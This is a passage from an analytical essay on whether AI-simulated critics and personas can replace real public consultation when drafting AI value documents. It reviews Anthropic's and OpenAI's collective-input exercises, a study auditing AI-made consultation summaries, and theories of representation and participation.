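| Only simulated critics | Nothing about real people until it asks them |
| Nobody | Nothing |

The second row follows from the arithmetic. If six of the 200 real people raise the point about typing and no simulated critic does, the simulated average is zero in both samples, so the estimate stays at the real figure of 3%. The simulated answers don't vary, so there is no correlation to use. One of the experiments that Wang and colleagues examined failed this way because the twins all gave the same answer.

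Increasing the simulated sample from 10,000 to a million changes none of this. A random sample of real people can also miss rare objections, so a review needs a separate search for them, using open questions and people chosen for their unusual situations. Recall and precision measure how well that search went.

Once the search finds an objection, the developer should put it to the real and the simulated sample in the same words. More people will agree with an objection they are shown than would have thought of it themselves, so the number who raise it in their own words and the number who tick a box measure different things. Neither number shows how serious the objection is, because one shared by only 3% of people may describe a danger that the rest have never had to consider.

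### Matching the method to the purpose and the risk

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when simulated people are enough. It is meant for political parties that want to replace focus groups, which are small moderated discussions, with simulated ones. A party using the paper's matrix first identifies the purpose of the discussion, which may be to compare options it already has, such as three campaign messages, or to learn how voters form and justify their views by talking to each other. The party then judges how much harm a wrong answer could do, and needs better evidence as the risk rises.

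| Purpose | Low risk: internal learning only | Medium risk: informs a limited, reversible decision | High risk: errors spread widely and cost a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing known options | Personas from a prompt or from data | Personas built from data, preferably checked by people | Simulations checked by people, then real groups or experiments before anything goes out |
| Learning what people care about and why | Human-led group | Human-led group | Human-led group |

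The paper works through an invented campaign. Simulated swing voters respond best to message A, but live groups prefer message B and have different doubts about A than the simulated voters did. The party chooses B, uses simulations to rehearse an opponent's attacks on it, and tests the revised message on a live group before buying advertisements. The example illustrates how the rules work, but nobody has tested whether they lead to better decisions.

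The matrix is easy to apply to a value document. Checking whether readers understand "decisive" in the same way carries low risk, and simulated readers built from simple labels are good enough for it. Choosing between two wordings for a draft that will go out for comment carries medium risk, since the comments may still change it. Choosing the wording that will train a widely used model carries high risk, and drafters can use simulations to find what to test but not to settle the choice. If they want to know why some families share these decisions, they have to talk to families.

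The 12 researchers in Hazra and colleagues' study valued the tool most when it suggested topics they had forgotten to ask about. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the bottom row, on learning what people care about, because a suggested topic is easy to reject and doesn't show that the topic matters to anyone. The model without simulated people also scored nearly as well on these suggestions, at 2.46 against 2.76, a gap small enough to be chance.

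Novelli and colleagues also worry that when simulations are easy to run, someone in an organisation who dislikes a result can repeat the simulation until a better one appears, which they call "results shopping". They recommend documenting how each simulation was designed and having a different team interpret the results. A developer should also keep a record of the runs it discards, because approval of a sentence by 50 simulated critics means little if four earlier sets of critics rejected it.

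Staff can also lose their skill at running real discussions. A real discussion takes weeks to arrange and a simulated one takes hours, so staff under pressure will keep choosing the simulation. They then get less practice at telling polite agreement from real support, or at noticing when a silence matters. For example, a developer needs moderators who would notice a daughter going quiet when her brother answers for their father.

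## What real reviewers have added, and what was lost

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how an AI system should behave, and both used the answers. It is fairer to compare simulated critics with these exercises than with an ideal consultation, because real participation also relies on small samples, and staff decide what to do with the responses.

### A constitution written from public votes

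In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the American public write and vote on rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe recruiting 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match on race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They invited only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, since pilots without this filter attracted spam. The filter would exclude someone like the dying mother in the end-of-life example, who may never have talked about chatbots but is affected when her daughter consults one.

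Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Staff removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because chatbots at the time could not report anything. Many assistants can now send messages, so it would be relevant today.

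Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement, a measure called group-aware consensus:

> score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose that group A is twice the size of group B. If 95% of A and 70% of B support a statement, it has 87% support overall and scores 0.67. A statement supported by 86% of each group is slightly less popular but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. To set the cut-off, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They then accepted public statements, from the highest score down, until they had the same number, so a different target would have changed the text even with the same votes.

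One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had the support of both groups. The constitution includes neither statement, so a reader can't tell that participants disagreed about this.

Three researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Other statements lost part of their meaning. One participant wanted the AI to "show concern for all but not try to inject its opinion", but the merged version required only that the AI stick with facts over opinion. The paper doesn't describe a step where participants approved the final 75 principles.

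### What the public's text changed

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. One addition was a principle that answers should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. This was clearly the public's contribution, since it came from three submitted statements and none of the 21 starting statements mentioned disability. The public's text also emphasized impartiality more, but the starting statements already included a call for balance on controversial political issues.

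The public's version also had nothing like the four principles in Anthropic's constitution about not offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies. The researchers had included a starting statement about respecting non-Western perspectives, but nothing like it survived. A sample of Americans may not protect the interests of people outside the United States, even if the votes are counted fairly.

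To test whether the text made a difference, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. Both matched the size and design of Claude Instant 1.2, a model from 2023. The model trained on the public's text relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test called BBQ, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful.

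The public's model was also more willing to answer controversial factual questions. It explained that the moon landings were real, while the other model declined to give a view. But the public's model refused political opinion questions more often, so its answers matched those of Americans slightly less closely than the other model's did, across the political spectrum. This is reasonable if people want an assistant to be impartial rather than to share their opinions. It also means a reviewer can't judge whether a model respects the public's wishes by checking how closely its opinions match theirs.

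The paper does not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution. Participants mostly agreed with one another, but they voted on broad principles, and Huang and colleagues point out that people who share a principle may still disagree about how to apply it.

### Judging answers instead of rules

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, to judge specific answers instead of abstract principles. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. They did not read the Model Spec, although participants in OpenAI's earlier pilot studies had reviewed proposed rules as well as answers.

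To compare people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data, so the 80% figure may partly reflect that training rather than support for the Spec. Running the model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the training.

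OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want an assistant to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, although it had the same people's rankings and reasons.

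OpenAI's staff then decided which proposals to accept. Two secondary sources, OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report these outcomes:

| Proposal | Outcome | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever party or politician it concerns | Adopted | The old wording left room for doubt |
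| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

The change that OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule, while the two it held back would have allowed the model to do more. OpenAI had reasonable grounds for caution, since participants had judged each answer in isolation and nobody had asked them to consider mass manipulation or child safety. But OpenAI could have explained those risks and asked them again. It concedes that it never checked the final proposals with participants. It also looked only for shared preferences and left disagreements for later research.

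People could comment only on prompts that OpenAI had chosen. If none of the prompts involved a dying patient, no participant could have said that care was missing, whereas on Polis anyone could have added a statement about it.

### Asking people for their reasons

People raise different concerns depending on what they are asked. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) compared the reasons people gave for preferring one answer to another with what people wrote when asked how AI should behave in general. Fairness terms appeared in 0.7% of the reasons and 11.5% of the general statements, and safety terms in 2.5% and 10.7%. People comparing a model's answers have little reason to mention something the model already does well. A review should therefore ask about both general principles and specific answers.

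The paper also shows why a choice without a reason is weak evidence. In one example, a user told a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and got two polite requests for clarification. A reviewer preferred the longer one because the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase the question in English, seemed dismissive. A model given only the reviewer's choice might infer that people want more detail.

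Bell and colleagues built a system that learns principles from such reasons. A language model rewrites each reason as a general principle, and software groups similar principles. The model then summarises the most typical ones in each group, and the system keeps the summaries that best predict which answers people preferred. It also adds principles from people's general statements about AI, favouring groups whose members wrote very similar things.

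The researchers showed 51 people a constitution of ten principles produced this way and another that a model had inferred from choices alone. Of the 51, 41 personally preferred the first. The reasons may not explain this preference, because only the first constitution also drew on the general statements, and most of its supporters mentioned ethics, safety or fairness. An experiment that used the same choices with and without their reasons would show whether the reasons made the difference.

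Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time and showed no clear preference for either set. Drafters who test each statement separately may therefore miss what people think of the whole document, so critics should see the complete text at least once. Because the system scores principles that none of the people concerned has seen, Bell and colleagues call the result only a candidate constitution, which those people should discuss and ratify.

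### What a summary leaves out

When thousands of people respond, drafters usually read a summary. Canada's government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people for its 2025–2026 national AI strategy, and used language models to sort them, with human checks. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compares two of the official summaries, one on education and skills and one on safety and public trust, with the submissions behind them. The study covers 5,253 submissions from about 2,860 people, 2,392 of whom answered on both topics.

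Software scored how similar each submission was in meaning to each of the six sentences in the relevant summary. A submission's coverage is its similarity to whichever summary sentence is closest:

> coverage = the highest of its six similarity scores

Suppose a summary of comments on the end-of-life sentence includes "Participants valued patient choice and asked for sensitivity towards families." The daughter's comment might score 0.62 against this. The ventilator user's comment about never being offered help at home might score no higher than 0.31 against any sentence in the summary. (The summary and scores are invented.)

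Average coverage was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Mahajan then replaced the summary with six submissions picked at random, and repeated this 2,000 times. The random submissions gave averages of 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries did 9.1% and 8.0% worse. Part of this gap may come from style, since public submissions are likely to resemble each other more than they resemble sentences in a government report.

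Mahajan classed people as effectively excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. That applied to 16.9% of submissions on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals reveal very little, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that line, even if the summary is excellent. It is more informative to see whose submissions fell below it. Some of the groups of similar submissions were:

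| Group of submissions | Topic | Number | Share classed as excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust in technology and oversight | Trust | 193 | 88.1% |
| Critique of educational technology | Education | 173 | 78.6% |
| Trust through transparency and regulation | Trust | 251 | 50.2% |
| Opposition to AI in society | Education | 387 | 40.3% |
| Rejection of AI | Trust | 321 | 33.0% |
| Scepticism towards AI in education | Education | 304 | 0.7% |
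| Workforce skills | Education | 335 | 0.0% |
| Building public trust in AI | Trust | 503 | 0.0% |

The two groups with the worst coverage were both critical of AI, and the best-covered groups mostly accepted the government's framing. But the pattern is less consistent than Mahajan suggests. Submissions sceptical of AI in education were well covered, while half of those calling for transparency and regulation fell below the coverage threshold.

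Low coverage also doesn't prove that a summary left someone out. As Mahajan acknowledges, "concerns about job displacement" may be a fair summary of a warning that AI will destroy the teaching profession, yet the two would score as only moderately similar. The score is most useful for choosing which submissions to reread. A review team could read the lowest-scoring ones in full and check whether the summary includes their points.

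Short submissions also had lower coverage, and those in confident, directive language had somewhat higher coverage, after adjusting for other features of the text. Models tend to write at length in the language of policy documents, so if a team summarises real and simulated critiques together, the summary could reflect the simulated critics more than the people. It is safer to summarise the two sets separately. The team could still use simulated critiques to test the summary, by planting a few distinctive objections among copies of the real submissions and checking whether the summary includes them.

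### Revising the text as views change

Even a well-summarised consultation goes out of date. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes ten teams that experimented with public input in 2023. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. In one team's sessions, a small group always felt strongly that an assistant should never refuse certain questions, and the majority repeatedly outvoted them. Participants in the same project gave 85% average support to a clause requiring regular updates to the policy.

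Beltoft and colleagues propose a procedure that addresses both problems, using Denmark as their example. Provisions could be marked not only "contested" but also "settled", when discussion produces agreement, or "underdetermined", when the document deliberately leaves a matter open, for instance because countries' laws conflict. Each statement would carry a record of who proposed it and why. The same body would draft both the majority and minority versions of a contested provision, since a separate body might write the minority's version badly. At scheduled reviews, a minority version could replace the majority's. The record would also show whether the same group kept ending up in the minority.

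This procedure could have kept the two opposing statements about individual liberty and the common good in the public's constitution, as rival versions of one provision, if discussion had not settled the dispute. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the procedure only in a computer model of citizens. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the deliberative body acted in good faith. This is some evidence that the procedure can resist sabotage, but the model did not test whether real Danes would take part or accept the result.

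OpenAI has not abandoned public input either. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company is still investing in collective alignment.

### What a simulation might have produced

Leaving aside whether people are owed a say regardless of what they add, some of their contributions look easier to simulate than others:

| Contribution | What a simulation could plausibly supply | What required real people |
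|---|---|---|
| Accessibility for people with disabilities | The principle | Evidence that both groups of voters supported it |
| Dislike of a dismissive answer | One possible reason among several | Knowing which reason was the real one |
| Support for erotica and tailored political content | Arguments in favour, if the model will make them | Evidence that many participants wanted them |
| Distrust of AI oversight | A general version of the complaint | The experiences behind it, and how many people share them |
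| Greater confidence that the public can guide AI, which two of the ten teams observed | Nothing | The change in the participants themselves |

The third row may be the hardest for a developer to simulate. Real participants asked OpenAI for things it had trained its models to avoid. If Hu and colleagues are right that safety training makes some views harder for a model to adopt, a developer's own model will be least likely to make such requests.

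The middle column is conjecture, because none of these projects ran simulated participants alongside the real ones. Researchers could start with existing data, since Huang and colleagues published their participants' statements and votes, and OpenAI released its participants' responses. They could give simulated critics the original Polis instructions and measure what share of the public's 275 statements they reproduce. But those statements may be in a current model's training data, so a high score could reflect memory rather than insight. To avoid this problem, researchers could use a new consultation and finalize the simulated critics' list before the first person responds.

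## Whether simulated objections can replace participation

If a developer ran that experiment and simulated critics reproduced nearly all of the public's 275 statements, its managers might ask why they should keep recruiting people. The answer depends partly on how accurate simulations become, but several objections to replacing people would apply even if simulations were perfect.

### The case for replacing people

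Most people affected by a value document will never have a say in it. For the dying mother, the realistic alternative to a simulated critic is that nobody raises her objections, because nobody was going to invite her onto a panel. Anthropic's 2023 exercise left out people who hadn't been discussing AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. According to the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026), participation efforts tend to engage the "usual suspects", and many therefore fail to reach underrepresented groups.

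Citizens' assemblies select their members at random, but a few dozen people still have to represent millions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* compares assemblies to a compressed photograph, which keeps the main features of the public and blurs the details, and suggests that AI may make the picture more accurate. On this view, a simulated panel is another imperfect sample, to be judged only by whether its errors are smaller than an assembly's.

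Simulated critics are also fast enough that a reviewer can repeat a review in a way no one could with a citizens' assembly. The reviewer can run the same panel fifty times, vary the order of the speakers, and see which objections keep appearing.

Finally, real consultation often achieves little. In a 2023 survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes "tick-the-box" exercises that governments run only because the law requires them. If people's comments change nothing, a simulation that improves the text may serve them better.

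The case for replacing participation with simulated objections assumes that the purpose of consulting people is to find out what they think. The case would be strongest if a simulated critic wrote exactly what the real person would have written. No such critic exists, but imagining one helps separate the objections to replacement that better models could resolve from those they could not.

### Where the advocates stop

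Two works recommend simulated participants, but neither proposes replacing people with them. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) propose having a language model write a whole discussion among invented people. Their instructions tell the model to create ten personas, identify missing perspectives, and revise the list. The personas then split into groups, name the values at stake, brainstorm policies, and finish with five options and the arguments for and against each.

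Rountree and Gastil demonstrate the method with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on mental health in schools. One persona asks where the information will go if schools start tracking pupils' mental health, and another, a school principal, replies that some pupils don't want their parents involved. Rountree and Gastil admit that real conversations are messier than this, and they leave comparing such simulations with real groups to later research.

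Their example of a policy use is a New Zealand health official facing a new virus. A model drafts a debate on lockdown rules in minutes, and the official spends an hour editing a five-page summary. Communities that have agreed to help then comment on the summary, and the whole process finishes within 72 hours. The simulated debate gives people something to correct when there is no time to organise a discussion. A developer could do the same with the end-of-life sentence by sending a simulated debate to hospices and disability organisations and asking them what is wrong with it.

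Rountree and Gastil argue that simulations should support human judgment and never replace it. They use the political theorist Cristina Lafont's phrase "anti-democratic shortcut" for full replacement, because decision-makers would have to defer blindly to a program. They also want organisers to disclose the model, the prompts, the number of runs, and how the simulation affected the decision.

They relax this limit once, suggesting that local governments, universities and businesses short of money could use simulations in place of citizens' assemblies. That reason hardly applies to a company that can afford to train a leading AI model. They are stricter about discussions that mix real and simulated participants, which they would allow only when little is at stake, and never as a substitute for trying to reach marginalised people.

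*Justice After Identity* starts instead from the idea that a model trained on many people's writing might offer a "view from everywhere". This reverses John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. According to the abstract, the paper includes data comparing human and model judgments, but the text only describes how researchers could collect them.

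Its account of personas is more useful to a reviewer. A model can imitate a group's vocabulary, its average survey answers, or the way its members weigh competing interests and disagree with one another. Only the last would justify treating the persona as a serious simulation, and few of the tests described earlier go beyond survey answers. Personas that pass a test of this deeper kind could help policymakers anticipate objections and notice wording that hides unequal burdens. But the paper calls using them in place of the people concerned "technocratic ventriloquism", because people have political standing as well as opinions.

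### Nobody chose the critic

Political standing includes a say in who speaks for you. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), a standard work on the subject, separates several meanings of representation. People may give a representative her authority, and may hold her to account afterwards. She may resemble them, as a jury ought to resemble its town. Or she may act in their interests and respond to their wishes. Simulated critics are meant to resemble the people they represent. The daughter didn't choose the critic that stands in for her, can't dismiss it, and probably doesn't know it exists.

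Even a perfectly accurate simulation of stakeholders would lack the authority to participate on their behalf. If your neighbour knew exactly how you would vote, he would still have no right to cast your ballot. An elected politician, however, has the authority to vote on her constituents' behalf until the next election, even if she misjudges what they want.

A defender of simulation can rightly reply that nobody authorised the real panels either, since no one elected the 1,002 Americans who voted on Anthropic's chatbot rules or the employees who write value documents. This limits what a developer can claim for a real panel, but each of those Americans agreed to take part, spoke for themselves and could leave.

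Drafters can judge a simulated critic's argument on its merits, even if nobody authorised the critic to speak for them. Authorisation matters when the developer treats the critic's words as somebody's consent, or as a reason to stop asking real people. A developer that tested a sentence only on simulated families can report that test, but it can't truthfully claim to have consulted families, however accurate the simulations were.

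### Speaking for other people

Even a useful argument can do harm through the way someone presents it. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff argues that a speaker's social position affects what her words mean and how much weight they carry. When privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they often strengthen their own authority without helping the others be heard.

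For generations, doctors, charities and relatives spoke for disabled people, often about where they should live and what treatment they should have. Disability activists responded with the slogan "Nothing about us without us". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson draw on this history to explain why it matters when a model describes a group the way outsiders imagine it.

In a simulated review, the developer chooses which stakeholders to simulate, writes the instructions and selects which answers the drafters read. An answer that begins "I use a ventilator" sounds authoritative because it is presented as personal experience, but nobody involved has had that experience. The drafters may feel that they have heard from a disabled person.

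A simulated critic that represented a group perfectly would correct false impressions of the group, but the developer would still control who speaks and when. The critic might also miss knowledge that people haven't yet put into words. Standpoint theorists, such as the philosopher Sandra Harding, argue that people who are disadvantaged by a social arrangement can come to understand it in ways that others don't. They have to work out this understanding, usually together.

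Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes how women in Ithaca, New York, in the 1970s compared what had happened to them at work, found that they had no word for it, and settled on "sexual harassment". A faithful simulation of any one of these women a month earlier would have expressed distress and perhaps self-blame, but not the concept. Producing the concept would have required simulating the meeting as well as the women. This may be possible in principle, but it is much harder than predicting one person's critique, and simulated groups already tend to agree too readily.

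Alcoff herself provides the best defence of simulation. She rejects the rule that people should speak only for themselves, because staying silent can mean abandoning those who have no chance to speak. She wants speakers to examine their motives, how their position shapes what they say, whom they answer to, and what effect their words will have. If no disabled person has joined the review, the drafters are better off reading a model's point about missing care than never considering it. But they should present it as an argument, such as "some people may ask to die because they lack help at home", without the invented "I". A disability organisation should also be able to correct it.

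*Justice After Identity* suggests another reply, that a model speaks from no particular position because it has no class, race or childhood of its own, but also gives good reasons to doubt this. Affluent and well-connected people produce more of the text models learn from. Developers then train models towards cautious, inclusive language, which may make a compromise sound wise while hiding a conflict of values.

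### What taking part gives people

Participation also affects the people who do it. Studies of citizens' assemblies and similar events have found that participants learn about the subject, become more confident in their ability to take part in politics, and sometimes trust institutions more. Rountree and Gastil cite this research and concede that a discussion between simulated people can't have these effects. Even if a model predicted exactly what the daughter would learn from talking to the disabled activist, the simulation would not teach it to her.

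The loss of power is more serious. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban renewal, ranked forms of participation by how much control people gain. She put consultation on the fourth of eight rungs and classed it as tokenism, because officials can listen and then do as they like. Simulated consultation belongs lower still, because it removes the power that participants have even without a vote. A real participant can refuse to continue, tell a journalist that the developer ignored her, or start a campaign with others who agree.

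After OpenAI declined to adopt changes suggested in its consultation, about 1,000 people outside the company could compare its published decisions with what they had asked for. If the panel is simulated, nobody outside the company can see its objections unless the company publishes them. A faithful simulation might even predict that the daughter would go to the press, but the developer could delete that prediction.

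The defender can reasonably reply that few users would take part. If 1,000 of an assistant's 100 million users do (an invented figure), the other 99.999% learn nothing from it. They benefit only if the document improves, so they may prefer whichever method improves it most for the money. This largely answers the argument from education, because the educational benefit is small at that scale. It doesn't answer the argument from power, because a few people who can object publicly also protect those who never took part, much as reporters in a courtroom protect defendants they have never met.

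The defender may add that consultations rarely give people much power, and the OECD's survey suggests that many citizens would agree. Replacing the participants would make that lack of power permanent, whereas developers could fix it by giving participants more influence, such as a right to a written answer or a vote on the final wording.

### Whether the cheap version drives out the real one

A developer could accept all of this, promise to use simulations only as a supplement, and still end up consulting fewer people. Simulations cost less, finish sooner and avoid the risk that participants will complain to the press. Governments have begun to provide some evidence on whether simulations displace real participation.

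The OECD warns that simulations of citizens might persuade governments that they no longer need to consult the public (*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, 2026, chapter "Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation"). It insists that simulations do not replace a government's duty to involve people. But the chapter describes tools for simulating citizens as likely to arrive soon, and gives no example of a government that has stopped consulting because of them.

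GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public*, an article from September 2026, describes Echo, an app that helps officials test draft announcements. An official pastes in a draft, and personas built from transcripts of real focus groups respond. The team tried it on a sample announcement of a $2 billion scheme to subsidise pay rises for lower-paid workers. A small-business owner persona complained about costs, regulation and staffing, and a critical intellectual persona asked what would change once the three years of subsidies ended. Clearer wording might answer the first objection, but the second is about the policy itself.

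GovTech describes Echo's output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and says it wants sharper focus groups, not fewer conversations with the public. This is close to what Rountree and Gastil recommend. But GovTech built the tool, and its account gives no figures on how many focus groups departments held before and after they had Echo. GovTech also notes that testing a message with real focus groups can take months, which is why an official with a deadline might skip them.

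The evidence elsewhere is thinner. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly turning to simulated opinion, but names no agency that does. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital twins (of the public)*, a directory page, notes that more projects are building synthetic publics to consult as a proxy for public opinion at a fraction of the cost.

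Simulated audiences may not be widely used in Britain. Ben Warner, a former government data adviser who co-founded Electric Twin, a company that sells them, complains in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* that procurement rules make it hard to sell to government. His complaint is more credible because he would gain from giving the impression that uptake is wide.

The clearest failure comes from the media. According to the New Statesman (2026), the American news site Axios cited a statistic in March 2026 that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a company that simulates people's responses with AI personas. Similarly, a developer's finding that "nine in ten simulated patients accept this sentence" could become a claim about real patients if someone repeated it without the word "simulated".

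These cases show that the tools exist, that some people want to sell them, and that readers can mistake their output for public opinion. None documents a consultation cancelled because a simulation was available, so displacement remains a plausible forecast. More accurate simulations would make it more likely, because they would give managers a better excuse to cut the budget for interviews. Two researchers make this prediction in *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, an opinion piece from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore. They also ask whether someone would feel heard if officials told her that a model had predicted her views.

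The best reply is that there is often no participation for a simulation to replace. Warner recalls working on a government climate plan for which officials lacked survey data on many questions and had no time to collect it. A simulation would have replaced guesswork. The OECD also counts delay in adopting AI as a risk, because some governments abandon participation when they can't afford it, and cheaper tools might make participation possible.

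Both effects could occur in the same organisation, and which is stronger probably depends on the budget. A developer can guard against displacement by setting the number of real participants and the funding for them before it runs any simulations. If it publishes those figures each year, outsiders can see whether they fall as the simulations improve.

### People who cannot take part

Some people can't join a review no matter how much a developer spends, so simulating them doesn't deprive them of a chance to participate. But the simulation can still displace the humans who would otherwise speak for them.

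The OECD's chapter suggests that synthetic citizens could represent future generations when governments make long-term policy. Nobody can ask these people for permission, so the argument from authorisation applies equally to simulations and human substitutes. Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, and the Japanese town of Yahaba has asked some residents to argue as if they were living in 2060. These human substitutes have advantages that a simulation lacks, because the commissioner can lose her job for doing it badly and the residents learn something from the exercise.

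Fidelity also means little for future people, since they have given no answers to compare with the simulated ones. The value document may even influence their beliefs, if they grow up asking an assistant trained on it for advice. A model made by the same developer could easily predict descendants who approve of the developer's values. It seems safer to use simulations to describe several conflicting futures and explore what could go wrong in each, such as a rule that later generations would find hard to undo. This approach relies on claims about future people's interests, which people can debate today, and doesn't require knowing their opinions.

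The end-of-life sentence makes the patient's own wishes decisive without specifying the patient's age. A simulated critic could usefully point this out, since a dying six-year-old who refuses an injection is also expressing a wish. But a model simulating the child will mostly repeat how adults imagine children, because adults write nearly all the text about them.

Children can also speak for themselves from quite an early age. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives any child capable of forming views the right to express them on matters that affect the child. A developer could ask a ten-year-old who has spent months in hospital what she wanted adults to ask her. For a toddler, nurses and parents can describe what distresses or comforts the child and answer questions about how they know. Parents may have interests of their own, so the developer shouldn't rely on them alone.

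Some people would be in danger if they took part in a consultation. A woman whose husband reads her messages can't safely say that relatives sometimes control what patients say. A dissident or an undocumented migrant may face similar risks. Unlike future people, these people already have opinions and could authorise someone to express them. Shelter staff, exiles and trusted organisations may be able to pass on their objections without identifying them.

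An accurate simulation can endanger these people. A critic built from the woman's interview might repeat a detail that her husband recognises, while one built from many survivors' published accounts would be safer but less like her. Their situation is one of the stronger cases for using simulated objections, provided that people who work with survivors check them first. The woman could also endorse an existing objection anonymously, so she would not have to write anything in a style that someone might recognise.

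### Letting people build their own critic

People who can take part have an option between a full consultation and a simulation made without them. Each person could help to build a critic, correct its mistakes and authorise the developer to use it on her behalf. The developer could then use it on many later drafts without involving her again, unless she withdrew her authorisation.

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tested a version of this with 12 people in the UK. The subject was home energy use, including electricity tariffs, electric car charging and discounts for accepting limits on power. He chose it partly because few people have settled views on these questions. People may also lack settled views on many sentences in a value document.

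Participants completed a survey about their values, personality, home and household. GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description, which served as the agent's instructions. In an online interview scheduled for an hour, participants corrected the description and added what they thought mattered. Many corrections made the descriptions less flattering. For example, one description called a participant calm and emotionally stable, but she wasn't sure that was true.

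Participants then answered three energy scenarios and compared their answers with the agent's. If the two differed substantially, the system used the participant's comments to update the agent's description of that person, and the agent tried again. Sometimes a small change was enough, but in other cases the description needed such specific detail that the agent risked fitting only that scenario. For instance, agents kept supporting cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households until their descriptions stated that the person preferred other forms of help.

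Finally, participants answered a new survey built around five scenarios, and Fell had the agents answer the same questions separately. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent did a good job of representing their preferences, one somewhat agreed, and one strongly disagreed. They gave these ratings without seeing how their agents had answered the new scenarios. When Fell compared the answers, the match ranged from full agreement on the direction of a person's answers to almost none. The agents also differed from people in consistent ways:

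| | Participants | Their agents |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing neither support nor opposition | Sometimes | Never |
| Strength of opinion | More moderate | More often "strong" |
| Answers to a question asking for a number | Varied widely | Clustered near the middle of the scale |
| Typical reasons | Family members and daily activities | Principles such as choice and transparency |
| Slower car charging when renewable power is scarce | Opposed, wherever the pair took opposite sides | In favour |

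Agents matched people best on questions where the participants mostly agreed with one another. On those questions, a typical answer is usually right, so the personal description hardly matters. A participant who saw only her own agent couldn't know this, and would naturally credit its good answers to the description she had helped write.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". He suggests that people may read general statements as personal, value something more because they helped to make it, and remember its successes better than its failures. Participants sometimes preferred the agent's answer to their own. One participant opposed automated control of his appliances until he read the agent's answer, then decided that he objected only to control by outsiders. The agent may have helped him understand his own view or persuaded him to change it. Either way, his agreement with the agent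 doesn't show that it had predicted his original view.

The study is small, and Fell presents the counts as illustrations of patterns, not as measurements. It had no comparison group that received ready-made agents, so it can't show that helping to build an agent caused participants to trust it. People's answers to unfamiliar questions also change from day to day, and Fell didn't ask anyone the same question twice, so some of the mismatch may come from the participants. But random changes wouldn't explain why the agents never gave neutral answers, or why they all took the same side whenever they disagreed outright with participants about slower charging.

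In one disagreement between a participant and their agent, the participant opposed a tariff proposal because, without safeguards, a sick child might not be able to keep warm. The agent recognised the need for safeguards but supported the proposal. In a review of values, the developer would have recorded an approval from an agent that the participant had corrected, tested and probably endorsed.

People may also give up control willingly. Most participants preferred to give general consent for future uses of their agent, be told about particular uses and be able to opt out. Fell points out that such agents would be based on real people but no longer directed by them. One-time consent about home energy is a weak basis for having an agent judge how an assistant should treat dying people.

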